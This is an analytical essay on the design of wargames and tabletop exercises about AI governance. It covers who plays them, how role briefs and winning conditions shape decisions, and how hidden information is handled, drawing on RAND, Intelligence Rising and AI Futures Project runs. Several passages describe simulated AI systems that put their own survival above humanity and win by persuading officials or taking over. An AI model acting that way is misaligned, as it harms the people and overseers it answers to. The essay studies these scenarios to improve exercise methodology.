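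Other things that characters would know are secret. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) raises this problem for exercises about nuclear crises, where outside researchers want to know how AI advice might change a commander's decisions but governments classify the systems that would give it. AI companies keep secrets too. After 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, its facilitators concluded that people who rely on public information probably have a "limited or flawed perception" of what is going on. Most of their players presumably rely on public information.

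Office-holders also have staff. A real secretary who asks how many hospitals would lose power in a network shutdown can expect an estimate by the evening, whereas a player has to guess. Office-holders have something to lose too, such as a career or a place in history, and a briefing cannot give players the same stakes.

Players will act too fast if they don't know the obstacles and do too little if they don't know the options. Not knowing the options may help explain why Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the governments in their game slow to make policy. A real ministry has lawyers and half-finished bills, while a player on a government team has to think up a policy during a turn.

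### Gaps in government and gaps in the players

Missing knowledge is a particular problem for RAND's exercises because their main product is a list of what players wished they had. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, the cyberattack scenario, players said they lacked a strong understanding of which infrastructure needed defending. They relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors and asked for something more detailed. Smith and colleagues treat such requests as suggestions for what the government might build, but a more detailed list may already exist that no one in the room had seen.

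Suppose the government has a plan for shutting down infected data centres, and one in ten former officials knows about it but only one in 100 junior analysts. If each person's chance of knowing is independent of the others', the chance that nobody in a group of 11 former officials knows of the plan is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31%. For a group of 12 junior analysts it is 0.99 to the power of 12, or about 89%. Most groups of analysts would wrongly report that no plan exists, and so would nearly a third of the groups of officials. Repeating the exercise with more groups of analysts would make the false finding look better established.

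Smith and colleagues' results are easier to trust where groups with different backgrounds agreed. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown of robots, vehicles and other networked machinery. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, so analysts' inexperience alone can't explain the doubt. The players could still be wrong, because officials who know of a classified plan can't mention it while notetakers are collecting material for a public report.

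### The exchange in *Science*

Real office-holders' greater knowledge is a reason to have only them play, but there are very few of them and they are busy. In 2018, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed running games with very large numbers of players instead. *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science*, argued that cloud computing and cheap software for building digital games had made this possible. Researchers could then build datasets big enough for quantitative analysis and repeat one another's experiments, which they can't do with a seminar of a dozen senior officials.

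In a letter to the same journal, *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) objected that players recruited in this way don't resemble the people who make such decisions. On this view, a thousand games played by members of the public could show precisely how the public plays without showing how those decision-makers would.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the researcher wants to learn. In a hypothetical experiment, some groups learn that an AI system is misaligned and others don't. The news raises support for shutting it down from 30% to 50% among students, and from 50% to 70% among officials. Students would be a bad guide to how many officials favour a shutdown, but a good guide to the effect of the news, which is 20 percentage points in both groups. The large-game approach needs only the effect to carry over, so the objection applies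 to it if the news would change support by different amounts among students and officials.

### Comparisons of elites with the public

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested this in a 2022 meta-analysis of 26 studies that ran the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary citizens. He made 162 comparisons of the size of the effect in the two groups. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of them, and in only 19 (11.7%) after he corrected for the false positives expected from so many comparisons. These results seem very encouraging for researchers who can only recruit students.

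Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the broad pattern but found a problem with how to interpret it. They set aside 23 of the comparisons, mainly placebos and questions with no political content. Of the remaining 139 treatments, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will appear to respond alike. The effects on the two groups differed significantly for 43% of the 28 treatments that affected the public and 63% of the 30 that affected elites.

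Those two percentages probably overstate the gap. Many of the elite samples were small. A treatment can look strong in a small sample partly by luck, which makes it more likely both to get onto the list of 30 and to differ from the result for the public. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions. It seems nobody yet knows how often officials and citizens respond differently to something that really affects them, and Kertzer's 88% agreement is not a good estimate of it.

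There is better evidence that the two groups start from similar positions. In the control groups of the same experiments, where nobody received a treatment, elites' and citizens' answers had a correlation of 0.87. Kertzer also matched 1,504 survey questions on foreign policy that 5,741 American foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public had answered between 1975 and 2018. Depending on the year, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. Once he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. So a good deal of the distance between leaders and the public seems to reflect what kinds of people become leaders and not what the job does to them. An organiser who can't get officials might therefore do better with middle-aged professionals than with undergraduates. (A high correlation doesn't mean equal answers, though. If officials were 20 points more hawkish on every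 question, the correlation would still be perfect.)

All of this is only a weak test of how much players' missing knowledge matters. Respondents in a survey experiment all read the same short text and usually choose from the same few answers, so an official has little chance to use what she knows about how her department works. In an exercise with open-ended moves, she can use that knowledge in every move.

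Officials also have mistaken beliefs that stand-ins may not share. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public in seven pairs of surveys. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups discussed how the public would react to the crisis. A player who judged the public's mood accurately might have given the president better advice than a real secretary would, and so made the game a worse guide to how a real crisis would go.

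### Experts and non-experts in the same game

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), from the group behind the *Science* proposal, later looked for the difference in the group's own online game, SIGNAL. Three players run the imaginary countries Green, Purple and Orange over five rounds, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. *Evidence of the unthinkable* reports on 425 games with 1,275 players, recruited from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for small jobs and the researchers' own contacts. The researchers asked players about their education, knowledge of nuclear issues and work in national security, and found only "negligible differences" in nuclear use between games with more and fewer players with such backgrounds.

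Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that somebody would use a high-yield nuclear weapon by about 40%, a statistically significant result. Players who reported knowing about nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of using a nuclear weapon first, though this result was weaker. The analysis covered so many characteristics and outcomes that one or two such results could easily be due to chance. For nuclear use of any kind, the estimate for a national security background is compatible with odds from about 19% lower to about 46% higher, so it does not rule out a difference that would matter to a defence ministry.

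The bigger difficulty is that the experts in the comparison were people with a degree or a job in national security, which is a long way from having sat in a cabinet. Very few SIGNAL players were over 50. The game also gives experts little chance to use what they know. Reddie and Goldblum deliberately made its world unlike any real conflict, so that players would respond to the strategic problem and not to their picture of a particular country. Someone who has negotiated with Beijing has no advantage in dealing with Orange. This makes it more reasonable to let anyone play, but the game can't reveal anything that depends on how real institutions work. The dispute over who should play is largely about how much of the real world a game should contain.

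A richer game provides similar, tentative evidence. Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* collected data from 580 players in 115 teams, drawn from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. She told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that some of her games included former foreign ministers or heads of state, and that experts on cyber operations and on nuclear weapons "play the crises very similarly", differing in the nuances. This suggests that organisers needn't worry much about which specialists they get, but it doesn't show whether they need specialists, because it only compares one sort of expert with another.

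### Who plays the AI exercises

AI exercises are for the most part neither large enough for Reddie's approach nor filled with the decision-makers the letter asks for. RAND at least publishes enough detail to check. Smith and colleagues give the following make-up for the four runs of Robot Insurgency:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
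| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players. In the third run, nine of the 12 people advising the president were junior analysts and none had been a principal. Someone who read only the accompanying text could easily miss this, because it says that two groups included principals and that two were a mix of former principals and analysts.

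RAND started with people whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed up recommendations and invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to get a good discussion, but it probably also produced a committee that knew and cared more about AI than a real one would, since presidents don't choose a treasury secretary for an interest in AI. Recruiting officials to fill gaps in what players know can therefore also bring in players who know things their characters wouldn't.

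According to Shenk and colleagues, the top request of the 119 officials, analysts and subject experts in RAND's Viral Uplift runs was for better biological surveillance and early warning. That request deserves more weight if it came from people who run such systems than if it came from people who had never seen one. We can't tell from the total of 119 which was the case, or whether officials and biologists sat at the same table, where each could have supplied knowledge the other lacked.

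Intelligence Rising has a different mix. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' clients arranged 38 runs for existing groups. Of these, 22 were for university courses, other training courses, student groups or academics, seven for think tanks or charities, four for AI companies, two for insurers and three for others. The list has no category for government departments, although half the teams in the game play governments. The AI company runs are potentially valuable because some of those players may have known from the inside how a company decides to release a model. The five runs at effective altruism conferences had between 20 and 60 players each, most of whom probably knew much more about AI risk than about running a ministry.

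Of the 43 runs, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in Belgium, Sweden or France, one in Singapore, and eight fully online. None took place in China. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several patterns about China, for instance that it is generally more consistent than the United States in its efforts to reduce AI risk, and that nationalising companies is easier there. These patterns may be true, but they come from sessions in which mostly Western groups decided what the Chinese leadership would do, so they are better evidence of how such groups imagine China than of how China would act.

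Large exercises can have this problem too. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president in a crisis near Taiwan. The players came from many countries, but the researchers acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective. They varied the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon, the training of its crew and whether China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Only China's posture affected the human teams' decisions. The researchers wrote China's part in advance and assigned it at random, so no player could portray it badly. If a player had to improvise that part, a weak portrayal could change what the American team does.

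Organisers also recruit where it is convenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an AI crisis exercise that the institute held alongside a Washington symposium on emerging technologies. Such an event attracts people who already work on these questions, and holding the exercise there saves them a separate trip.

### Playing an AI more capable than any human

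Recruitment can't solve the problem when the character is more intelligent than every possible player. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person has to play AI systems that become better than humans at almost everything. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, took this role in a run with about a dozen people. Dice rolled at the start determined that the AI wasn't malicious but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if it couldn't have both. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Adler still had to plan with his own abilities, and he writes that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's.

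The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. Ordinary wargames benefit from opponents for this reason, since another person may think of a move that you wouldn't. Opponents don't solve the problem when a player acts as an AI system, because the moves that matter most may be ones that no human would think of. A real system could also run as thousands of copies working on separate problems, whereas one human player has half an hour to decide what all of them do, and in some runs has to play several AI systems with conflicting goals.

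All this makes the AI at the table too weak, but other features of the exercise can make it too strong. A player can announce that their AI persuades a senator without finding the words that would persuade her, and the attempt succeeds if the facilitator agrees that the AI is that good. One participant in a run that the AIs won easily reported that the AIs could in effect take over through persuasion early in the game, before they were superhumanly good at it, because everyone important already had an AI adviser. The same participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. A human player can't settle that by playing well, because the exercise assumes how persuasive the AI is.

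Such runs can still be informative, especially when the AI player wins. If a person thought up the winning plan in 30 minutes, a more capable system could find that plan or a better one, so the win is a warning. A loss is much less informative, because a better plan might have worked. Similarly, one successful break-in during a penetration test proves that a computer network has a weakness, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the network is secure.

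The argument holds only if the facilitator gave the AI no abilities that such a system would lack, and if the humans opposing it were no more handicapped than the AI. The second condition is easy to forget. In Adler's run, the president had a chief of staff but no government, and one person played everyone working on AI safety. Real defenders would have many more people to notice that something was wrong, and probably AI systems of their own. A win that depends on nobody having had time to check a server log is weak evidence about a world where thousands of people do that for a living.

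### Safeguards

PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's educational site, advises that players in an analytic game should mirror real decision-makers in expertise and demographics. This rule suits some purposes but is too strict for others. To show that something could happen, an organiser can use anybody who makes feasible moves, provided that someone with experience of the office checks the moves afterwards. Learning why it might happen requires players whose reasons resemble those of real officials, and a few former senior officials are more useful than 100 students. Testing whether a factor changes the outcome takes many groups, which usually means using non-experts, but the researcher should then run fewer groups of officials to see whether the effect has the same direction. For claims about how often something would happen, there may be no adequate substitute for the office-holders.

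The Project on Nuclear Gaming, which developed SIGNAL, lets anyone play the online version, uses a board version with knowledgeable and expert players, and runs a looser tabletop exercise with elite players as a benchmark for the other two. AI governance has no comparable set of matched exercises, though RAND's two-hour format would be a practical place to start.

Organisers can replace some of what a staff would provide. In RAND's exercises, a subject expert briefs the players and answers questions, and the players receive courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. Players may choose among these options without asking what is missing, so organisers should record which options the players were given and which they proposed themselves. An adviser on call who has worked in the relevant department could also help by saying how long something would take or who would block it.

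Players will still lack some knowledge their characters would have. After the run, organisers can ask two or three people who have held the relevant post whether each plan or capability that players reported missing already exists. Those people may not be able to answer in full, but even "don't put that one in your report" is useful. Removing the gaps they rule out leaves a shorter and more credible list.

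Former officials and scholars who have studied particular institutions are better choices to play foreign governments than people recruited only for their nationality. Serving Chinese officials are unlikely to come, and a Chinese student in London may know no more about the Politburo than her British classmates do. A partner organisation could also run the same exercise in Beijing or Singapore. If the American team's decisions change when Chinese players take the Chinese roles, the organisers should re-examine earlier conclusions about escalation.

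A small team with skills in areas such as hacking and persuasion should play the AI, rather than one volunteer. If the AI is supposed to persuade a senator, for example, the organisers can ask the team to write the message and have people outside the exercise judge whether it would persuade them. This kind of test is impossible when the AI is assumed to be more capable than any human, so the organisers should write down the assumed ability before play begins and repeat the run with a weaker assumption.

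Finally, every account of an exercise should describe who played in each run, as RAND's does for Robot Insurgency. It should also explain how the organisers found the players and which roles they took. The results of a run with three former principals mean something different if they played the president's closest advisers than if they played the departments of energy and commerce while a junior analyst played the Pentagon.

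## How an assigned role changes decisions

Even well-chosen players have to play somebody, and what they decide depends partly on how the organisers describe that person. *Social irresponsibility in management* (Armstrong, 1977) shows how large the effect can be. Groups of people played the board of a drug company, modelled on the American firm Upjohn, that had to decide what to do about a dangerous drug it sold. None of the 57 control groups took the drug off the market, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. In a questionnaire, 97% of respondents called that decision irresponsible. Armstrong also ran the case with a different role. He told some boards that directors should represent everyone with an interest in the company, and made up others from representatives of the various groups. Only 22% of these 116 boards chose the most harmful option. (They also received information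 on how the decision would affect stockholders, employees and customers, so the new role may not account for the whole difference.)

### What a role brief sets

A role brief can set the character's identity, goals and temperament, the actions open to them, and what counts as winning.

Players' roles change how they read the scenario. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people learned which side's lawyer they would play and then read about a legal dispute. Everyone read the same material, but each side interpreted it in its own favor, and the two sides disagreed about what a fair judgment would be. In an AI exercise, a player who already knows that she runs the company may well read a model's odd test result as a glitch, while the player cast as the regulator reads it as a warning. Real executives and regulators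 presumably also interpret evidence to suit their positions, which is a reason to assign roles before players read the scenario.

A role's goals determine which outcomes a player tries to bring about, as they did for Armstrong's boards. Goals are hard to write for an AI company, which may say that it exists to benefit humanity but also has investors to repay. If the brief mentions only the investors, players will probably run the company more recklessly, and part of the finding will then come from how the designer wrote the brief.

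Temperament includes patience, appetite for risk and readiness to trust. Because of it, one president might offer Beijing a treaty and another might bomb a data centre, even though both want to avoid an AI catastrophe. If the brief doesn't mention temperament, players bring their own to the role.

Players tend to use the actions the rules allow. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players of Intelligence Rising, at least one of a team's two actions per round must be public, so each team can take one secret action every round. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that deception was common in their runs and link it to the rule on secret actions. The same people would probably have deceived each other less in a game where governments could act only through published laws.

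### Acting out real conflicts

Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether people playing roles would reach the decisions that the real parties to a conflict had reached. This work provides the best evidence that an exercise's designers don't wholly determine its results, even though a brief can alter decisions this much.

Green's role-players were mostly students. Each read a description of one role, then a description of the conflict, usually with the names disguised. In the sessions Green ran himself, they wore badges with their characters' names, met the other parties and negotiated in character, usually for half an hour to an hour. Each group then matched its decision to one on a list. Other participants read about the same conflicts and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also sent the material to game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically.

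The 2002 study covered six conflicts. On average across them, 64% of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgment. Picking from the lists at random would have been right 27% of the time. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped Armstrong's drug company, because in that case only one side had players. The percentages of correct forecasts for the remaining eight were:

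| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seeking a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telecoms company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment decision at a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
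| Employee's dispute over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play produced the most accurate forecasts in all eight conflicts. When Green used the most common decision among the role-play groups as a single forecast, it was right for seven of the eight, compared with three for the game theorists.

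Thinking about the roles without acting them out doesn't seem to help. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked people to consider how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision in nine conflicts. Students of organisational behaviour were right 33% of the time, and postgraduates at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Chance was 28%. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones. This suggests that an analyst who tries to consider a crisis from Beijing's perspective on her own gains very little, and that most of the benefit of role-play comes from interacting with people who want something different.

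That would favour exercises in which players face opponents, such as Intelligence Rising. But the steel company case is encouraging for RAND's format, which has no opponents. Groups of ten students played managers on the company's policy committee, each with their own interests to protect, and 10 of the 17 groups made the same choice as the real committee. A simulated Principals Committee is a similar kind of meeting, as long as the player representing the Treasury argues for the Treasury's interests.

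### How far the forecasting results carry over

Erev and colleagues, and also Goodwin, argued that the conflicts in the 2002 study may not have suited game theorists. In response, Green added three conflicts of types to which game theorists had applied their methods. The game theorists did better on these, at 39%, but role-play reached 63%. Green concedes that the game theorists don't seem to have built formal models, so he may have tested their opinions and not game theory itself. This dispute matters less for AI exercises, because the comparison of role-play with chance and with unaided judgment doesn't depend on it.

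Independence is a more relevant concern, because four of the six sets of role-play results in the 2002 study came from earlier work by Armstrong, a long-standing advocate of the method. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) praised the size of the improvement that Green had found, but he was not an outside judge. However, the two sets that Green collected himself, on the steel company and the nurses, support the same conclusion.

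The role-players also chose from a list of possible decisions, about four per conflict on average. For six of the eight conflicts, somebody had written the list after the real decision. The role-players therefore knew that the right answer, or something close to it, was on the list. A team in Intelligence Rising can do almost anything, and no list of what governments will do about AGI contains a known right answer. Eight conflicts is also a small sample, as Green says, and only the dispute over the Euphrates was between governments.

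The role briefs also differ. Green could describe a nurses' negotiator accurately because the negotiator existed, and he checked his account with the people involved, whereas a brief for the American president in 2029 is largely a guess. Green's results show that people can turn a good description of a conflict into a good forecast, but not what happens when the description is wrong. Armstrong's boards suggest that players will follow a wrong description anyway.

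Even under these favourable conditions, 38% of the individual role-play forecasts were wrong. Green got seven of the eight conflicts right only by pooling at least ten groups per conflict. Many AI exercises report just one or two runs of a scenario, which is a reason for caution in reading their results as forecasts.

### Playing China and playing the president

The roles in AI exercises are also harder to play than a nurse or a union negotiator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many of their mostly Western players were much more comfortable playing Western actors than playing China or Chinese AI companies. Players became more confident in their portrayals over the years, but the facilitators say it isn't clear whether the more confident portrayals were more accurate. Even American players struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of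 the other.

The rules often require such a switch, because a dice roll weighted by events in the game decides the US election every two turns. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive to trust and agreements and tended to end badly for the world. The extent of the disruption typically depended on how the players portrayed the new president. The facilitators think the portrayals varied because it is uncertain what such a president would do, but they may equally have varied because players were improvising a Republican after an hour as a Democrat. Clumsy switching alone, though, should also cause trouble when a Democrat replaces a Republican, and the report mentions only changes from Democrat to Republican. At least two explanations remain. The parties may really differ, or the results may reflect the politics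 of the players, whom the facilitators describe as younger, more educated and more affluent than average.

Players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize AI safety and were at least as diligent about it as those playing the United States. When China won the race, the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as the game allowed. Watching this influenced the facilitators, who write that over the years they have grown more accepting of China winning, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states.

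This finding is hard to interpret because players may portray China inaccurately, and we don't know in which direction. Players who don't know how Chinese officials argue among themselves may play the government as a single rational planner. They may also fill the gaps with their own views, and many of these players were already worried about AI safety, which could make the China in the game more careful than the real one. But an uneasy player could just as well fall back on a stereotype of a ruthless rival and make it less careful.

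The rules may have contributed too. The American team had to contest elections and often spent its actions on them, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no equivalent for China. Facilitators also made it harder for the American team to nationalise a company, for instance by adding a check for opposition in Congress. A Chinese team that faces neither constraint will look steadier than its rival whoever plays it. This leaves a conditional claim, that a government able to direct its companies and keep the same policy for a decade has an advantage in making AI safe. People who study the Chinese government would have to judge whether it would use that advantage for safety.

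### Two runs with a careful superpower

In two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the organisers deliberately set how one government would behave. In the first, which used a scenario similar to one called "Plan A", the US executive was much more worried about AI catastrophe, and much more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, the other human players acted as the organisers expect their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

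A participant in both runs attributed the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause, China's alternative is probably to lose the race, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In the Plan A run, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose Washington and wouldn't back China's counterproposal. If China proposes a pause, the United States can refuse, keep its lead in computing power and accept some risk that the AIs take over. In the Optimal China run, China couldn't offer the United States anything better.

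This is a good argument, and two runs are enough to reveal it. It doesn't depend on the number of runs, because anyone can check it against what they know of the chip supply or Brazil. The runs also show that a pause led by a careful American government is at least conceivable under the exercise's assumptions.

The two runs can't show that an American government's caution is enough to save the world or that a Chinese government's caution is useless. If the roles made no difference and the humans won half of all runs by luck, they would still win the first run and lose the second a quarter of the time. The runs also differed in other ways. The organisers draw the AI's goals afresh for each run from a set that includes both benign and hostile ones, and the AI in the second run badly wanted power. China's temperament also differed slightly from the American one, because its government considered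 American dominance of AI unacceptable, which must have made some deals harder to reach.

The two runs also lack a baseline in which both governments behave as expected. The AIs might have won even faster in that baseline, which would mean that China's caution helped, but not enough. There is no run with two careful governments either, though that is probably the one a diplomat would most like to see.

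Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that China could have played more boldly. He agreed that China was in a difficult position because the scenario started only about nine months before superintelligence, but he wanted to try again with China pushing harder for a deal early on. If he is right, the outcome depended on how the player negotiated, which the brief couldn't control. A player who is told that her government is worried about AI can act on that, but telling her that it is competent doesn't make her a better negotiator.

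### How winning conditions produce a race or a truce

Some exercises also tell players how to win, and this can override everything else in the brief. In an invented example, a team can deploy its most advanced AI now, with a 50% chance that it is safe, or spend a turn on safety research and raise the chance to 80%. If it waits, there is a probability r that its rival deploys first, with a system that has a 50% chance of being safe. The team's expected score from waiting is then

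(1 − r) × score if the rival also waits + r × score if the rival deploys

The three rows below use the same odds and differ only in what the organisers reward.

| Scoring rule | Deploy now | Wait, and rival waits | Wait, and rival deploys | Team should deploy if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for your own safe AI, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 1 for your own safe AI, 0 for a rival's, −10 for a catastrophe | −4.5 | −1.2 | −5 | 87% |
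| 1 for anyone's safe AI, 0 for a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Never |

Under the first rule, a catastrophe is no worse for the team than coming second, so it races even when its rival will probably wait. Under the second, it races only if it is nearly certain that its rival will race. Under the third, it has no reason to race. Someone who saw only the decisions might conclude that the three teams had very different leaders.

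Intelligence Rising is closest to the first rule. According to the players' slides, a team wins if it safely develops AGI or an equivalent set of AI services, or if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if somebody develops such a technology without enough safety measures, or if the global stability score falls to zero. A team gets no credit under these rules for living safely in a world that its rival leads. The slides also include the instruction to "try to embody the character", which can conflict with playing to win, because a cautious president might prefer second place to a large risk to everyone's lives.

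This is another reason to be careful with the finding that no team held back its most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the victory conditions among the rules behind two other patterns, in which companies neglect safety until the very end and losing blocs attack the leader. They also say that states often accumulate soft, hard or cyber power because these are ways to win. Real states also seek power, for their own reasons, so the rule may well be realistic. But because the designers wrote that incentive into the game, a run in which states seek power can't confirm that real states do.

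The shared loss, by contrast, encourages restraint. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10, and in an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. A team that would have launched a cyberattack at 7 has good reason to negotiate at 2. Players may be learning the value of restraint at that point, or they may just be reacting to the score.

Knowing that the game is about to end also affects players' decisions. In the few runs where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, at least one team usually broke the agreement. A player who breaks a promise on the last turn faces no later consequences in the game, whereas a real government expects to face the same rivals next year.

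### How closely to play the part

Organisers also have to decide how strictly players should keep to their roles. Green's participants had to stay in character throughout. Smith and colleagues ask only for light role-play, and some other groups in RAND's series are assigned no office and draw on their own skills and experience. Nobody seems to have compared these approaches on conflicts with a known outcome, so the accuracy that Green found with full role-play may not extend to the lighter kinds.

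An anecdote from Green suggests what light role-play could lose. In the 1990s, when New Zealand was breaking up its state electricity generator, Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the competing generators in a series of trading simulations. The executives behaved so differently in their roles from how they thought market participants should and would behave that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". If the rules had let the executives set their roles aside whenever a decision seemed wrong to them, the simulations might never have produced the warning. This is only one case, and nobody collects the cases in which a role-play was wrong and its players were right to ignore it.

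Light role-play works better when the organisers want ideas. Players who are free to depart from their office's position can propose things that no defence secretary would say aloud, and nobody has to pretend to be a particular politician. However, readers can't tell whether a recommendation reflects the office's position or the player's own view. Light role-play suits RAND's search for missing plans and capabilities, but it would be much less suitable for studying conflict between departments.

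People who play their own jobs don't have to imagine how someone else would act. Two of RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups included current or former senior officials in roles that they knew directly. The mistakes such players make are also informative. In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement. One player said afterwards that the animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared" and that probably nobody had worked out a proper strategy. This would mean little if students had played the charity directors, but these players were the movement's own leaders. The same 19 people also had to play governments, AI companies and the meat industry. Sentient Futures matched roles to players' existing expertise, but it says that the exercise was only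 as good as the players' ability to model their characters' perspectives.

People playing their own job may be more guarded than people playing an invented character. An executive who plays the head of her own company in front of colleagues and notetakers has a reputation to protect, so she is unlikely to show how she would cut corners on safety. Someone who plays the head of a rival company can show this freely. It may be worth having the executive play both roles.

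### Safeguards

The most useful precaution is to write several temperaments for each important role and assign them at random. The AI Futures Project already chooses the AI's goals at random and could do the same for presidents' temperaments. A careful and an ordinary version of both the American and the Chinese government would give four combinations, and the Plan A and Optimal China runs cover two of them. If the humans lose in all four, temperament probably doesn't determine the outcome. If they repeatedly win, but only when the American government is careful, the argument about bargaining power becomes much more convincing.

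Swapping roles helps to separate the effect of the role from that of the player. The American and Chinese teams play the scenario, then exchange roles and play it again. If the Chinese government puts safety first both times, the brief or the rules are probably responsible. If the same players put safety first in both roles, the priority came from them. Everyone already knows the scenario in the second run, which affects the comparison, so the organisers need several groups and preferably a second scenario of similar difficulty. They can handle American elections more simply by having a different player, briefed as the other party's president, wait outside the team and take over if a dice roll changes the president.

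To check a portrayal of China, organisers can give a written record of the team's decisions to two or three people who study Chinese politics and ask how plausible each decision would be for that government. The raters shouldn't know how the run ended, because knowing an outcome affects how people judge the decisions that led to it. They should also rate the American team, because a Western group may be just as wrong about Washington without feeling uneasy about it. The raters will inevitably disagree to some extent. When Green showed five people the real decisions and asked them to rate how useful various forecasts would have been, their agreement was only modest (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). If specialists on China disagree that much about a decision, the report should say so and draw no important conclusions from that decision.

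Players can also report when they left character by marking each major decision, after every turn, as what the character would do, what they themselves thought was right, or what would help them win. Players may not always know why they made a decision, and few will admit that they made one to win. But if a team playing China marks half of its safety research as what the players themselves thought was right, researchers should not count that team's safety research as evidence of what China would do.

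Organisers who want to learn about real decisions should consider setting no winning condition, or should run the scenario under two different ones and check whether the race occurs under both. They should also avoid telling players which turn is the last.

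## What is hidden and what players guess

Organisers may want to hide several things from players, including which turn is the last. Governments make decisions without knowing what their rivals are planning or who has attacked them, and they may not know what goals their own AI systems are pursuing. Telling players all this would remove much of the difficulty from the exercise. But players try to guess what they haven't been told, and they have clues that real officials don't, such as the invitation to the exercise.

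### Ways to keep players in the dark

Some rules let teams keep secrets from each other, such as those in Intelligence Rising, which allow secret moves. In one online run, the player acting as China put large resources into secret moves from the start and gained a strong lead in cyber power. The player acting as Alphabet later wanted to develop human-level AI in secret too, but didn't understand how secret actions worked and did the research openly. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. The facilitator thought afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project hidden. Much of what happened came from one player's confusion about the rules, but someone who read only the sequence of events might take it as a lesson about openness between rivals.

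A single player can also have private information, such as the AI systems' goals in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Members of RAND's imaginary committee all hear the same briefing from the same expert. This simplifies reality, since a real CIA director would arrive knowing things that the treasury secretary didn't.

Organisers reveal some other facts late. For example, they decide before play who carried out an attack and tell the players a turn later. Or they hand out intelligence that fits more than one explanation, and perhaps never reveal which is right. But if a hidden state is supposed to affect events, somebody has to settle it before play begins. If a facilitator makes up an AI system's goals only when a player asks to test the system, it isn't really a test, because there are no goals yet to detect.

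### Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario depends on initially withholding from players the source of a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first turn, players learn that the attack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power, and that intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world.

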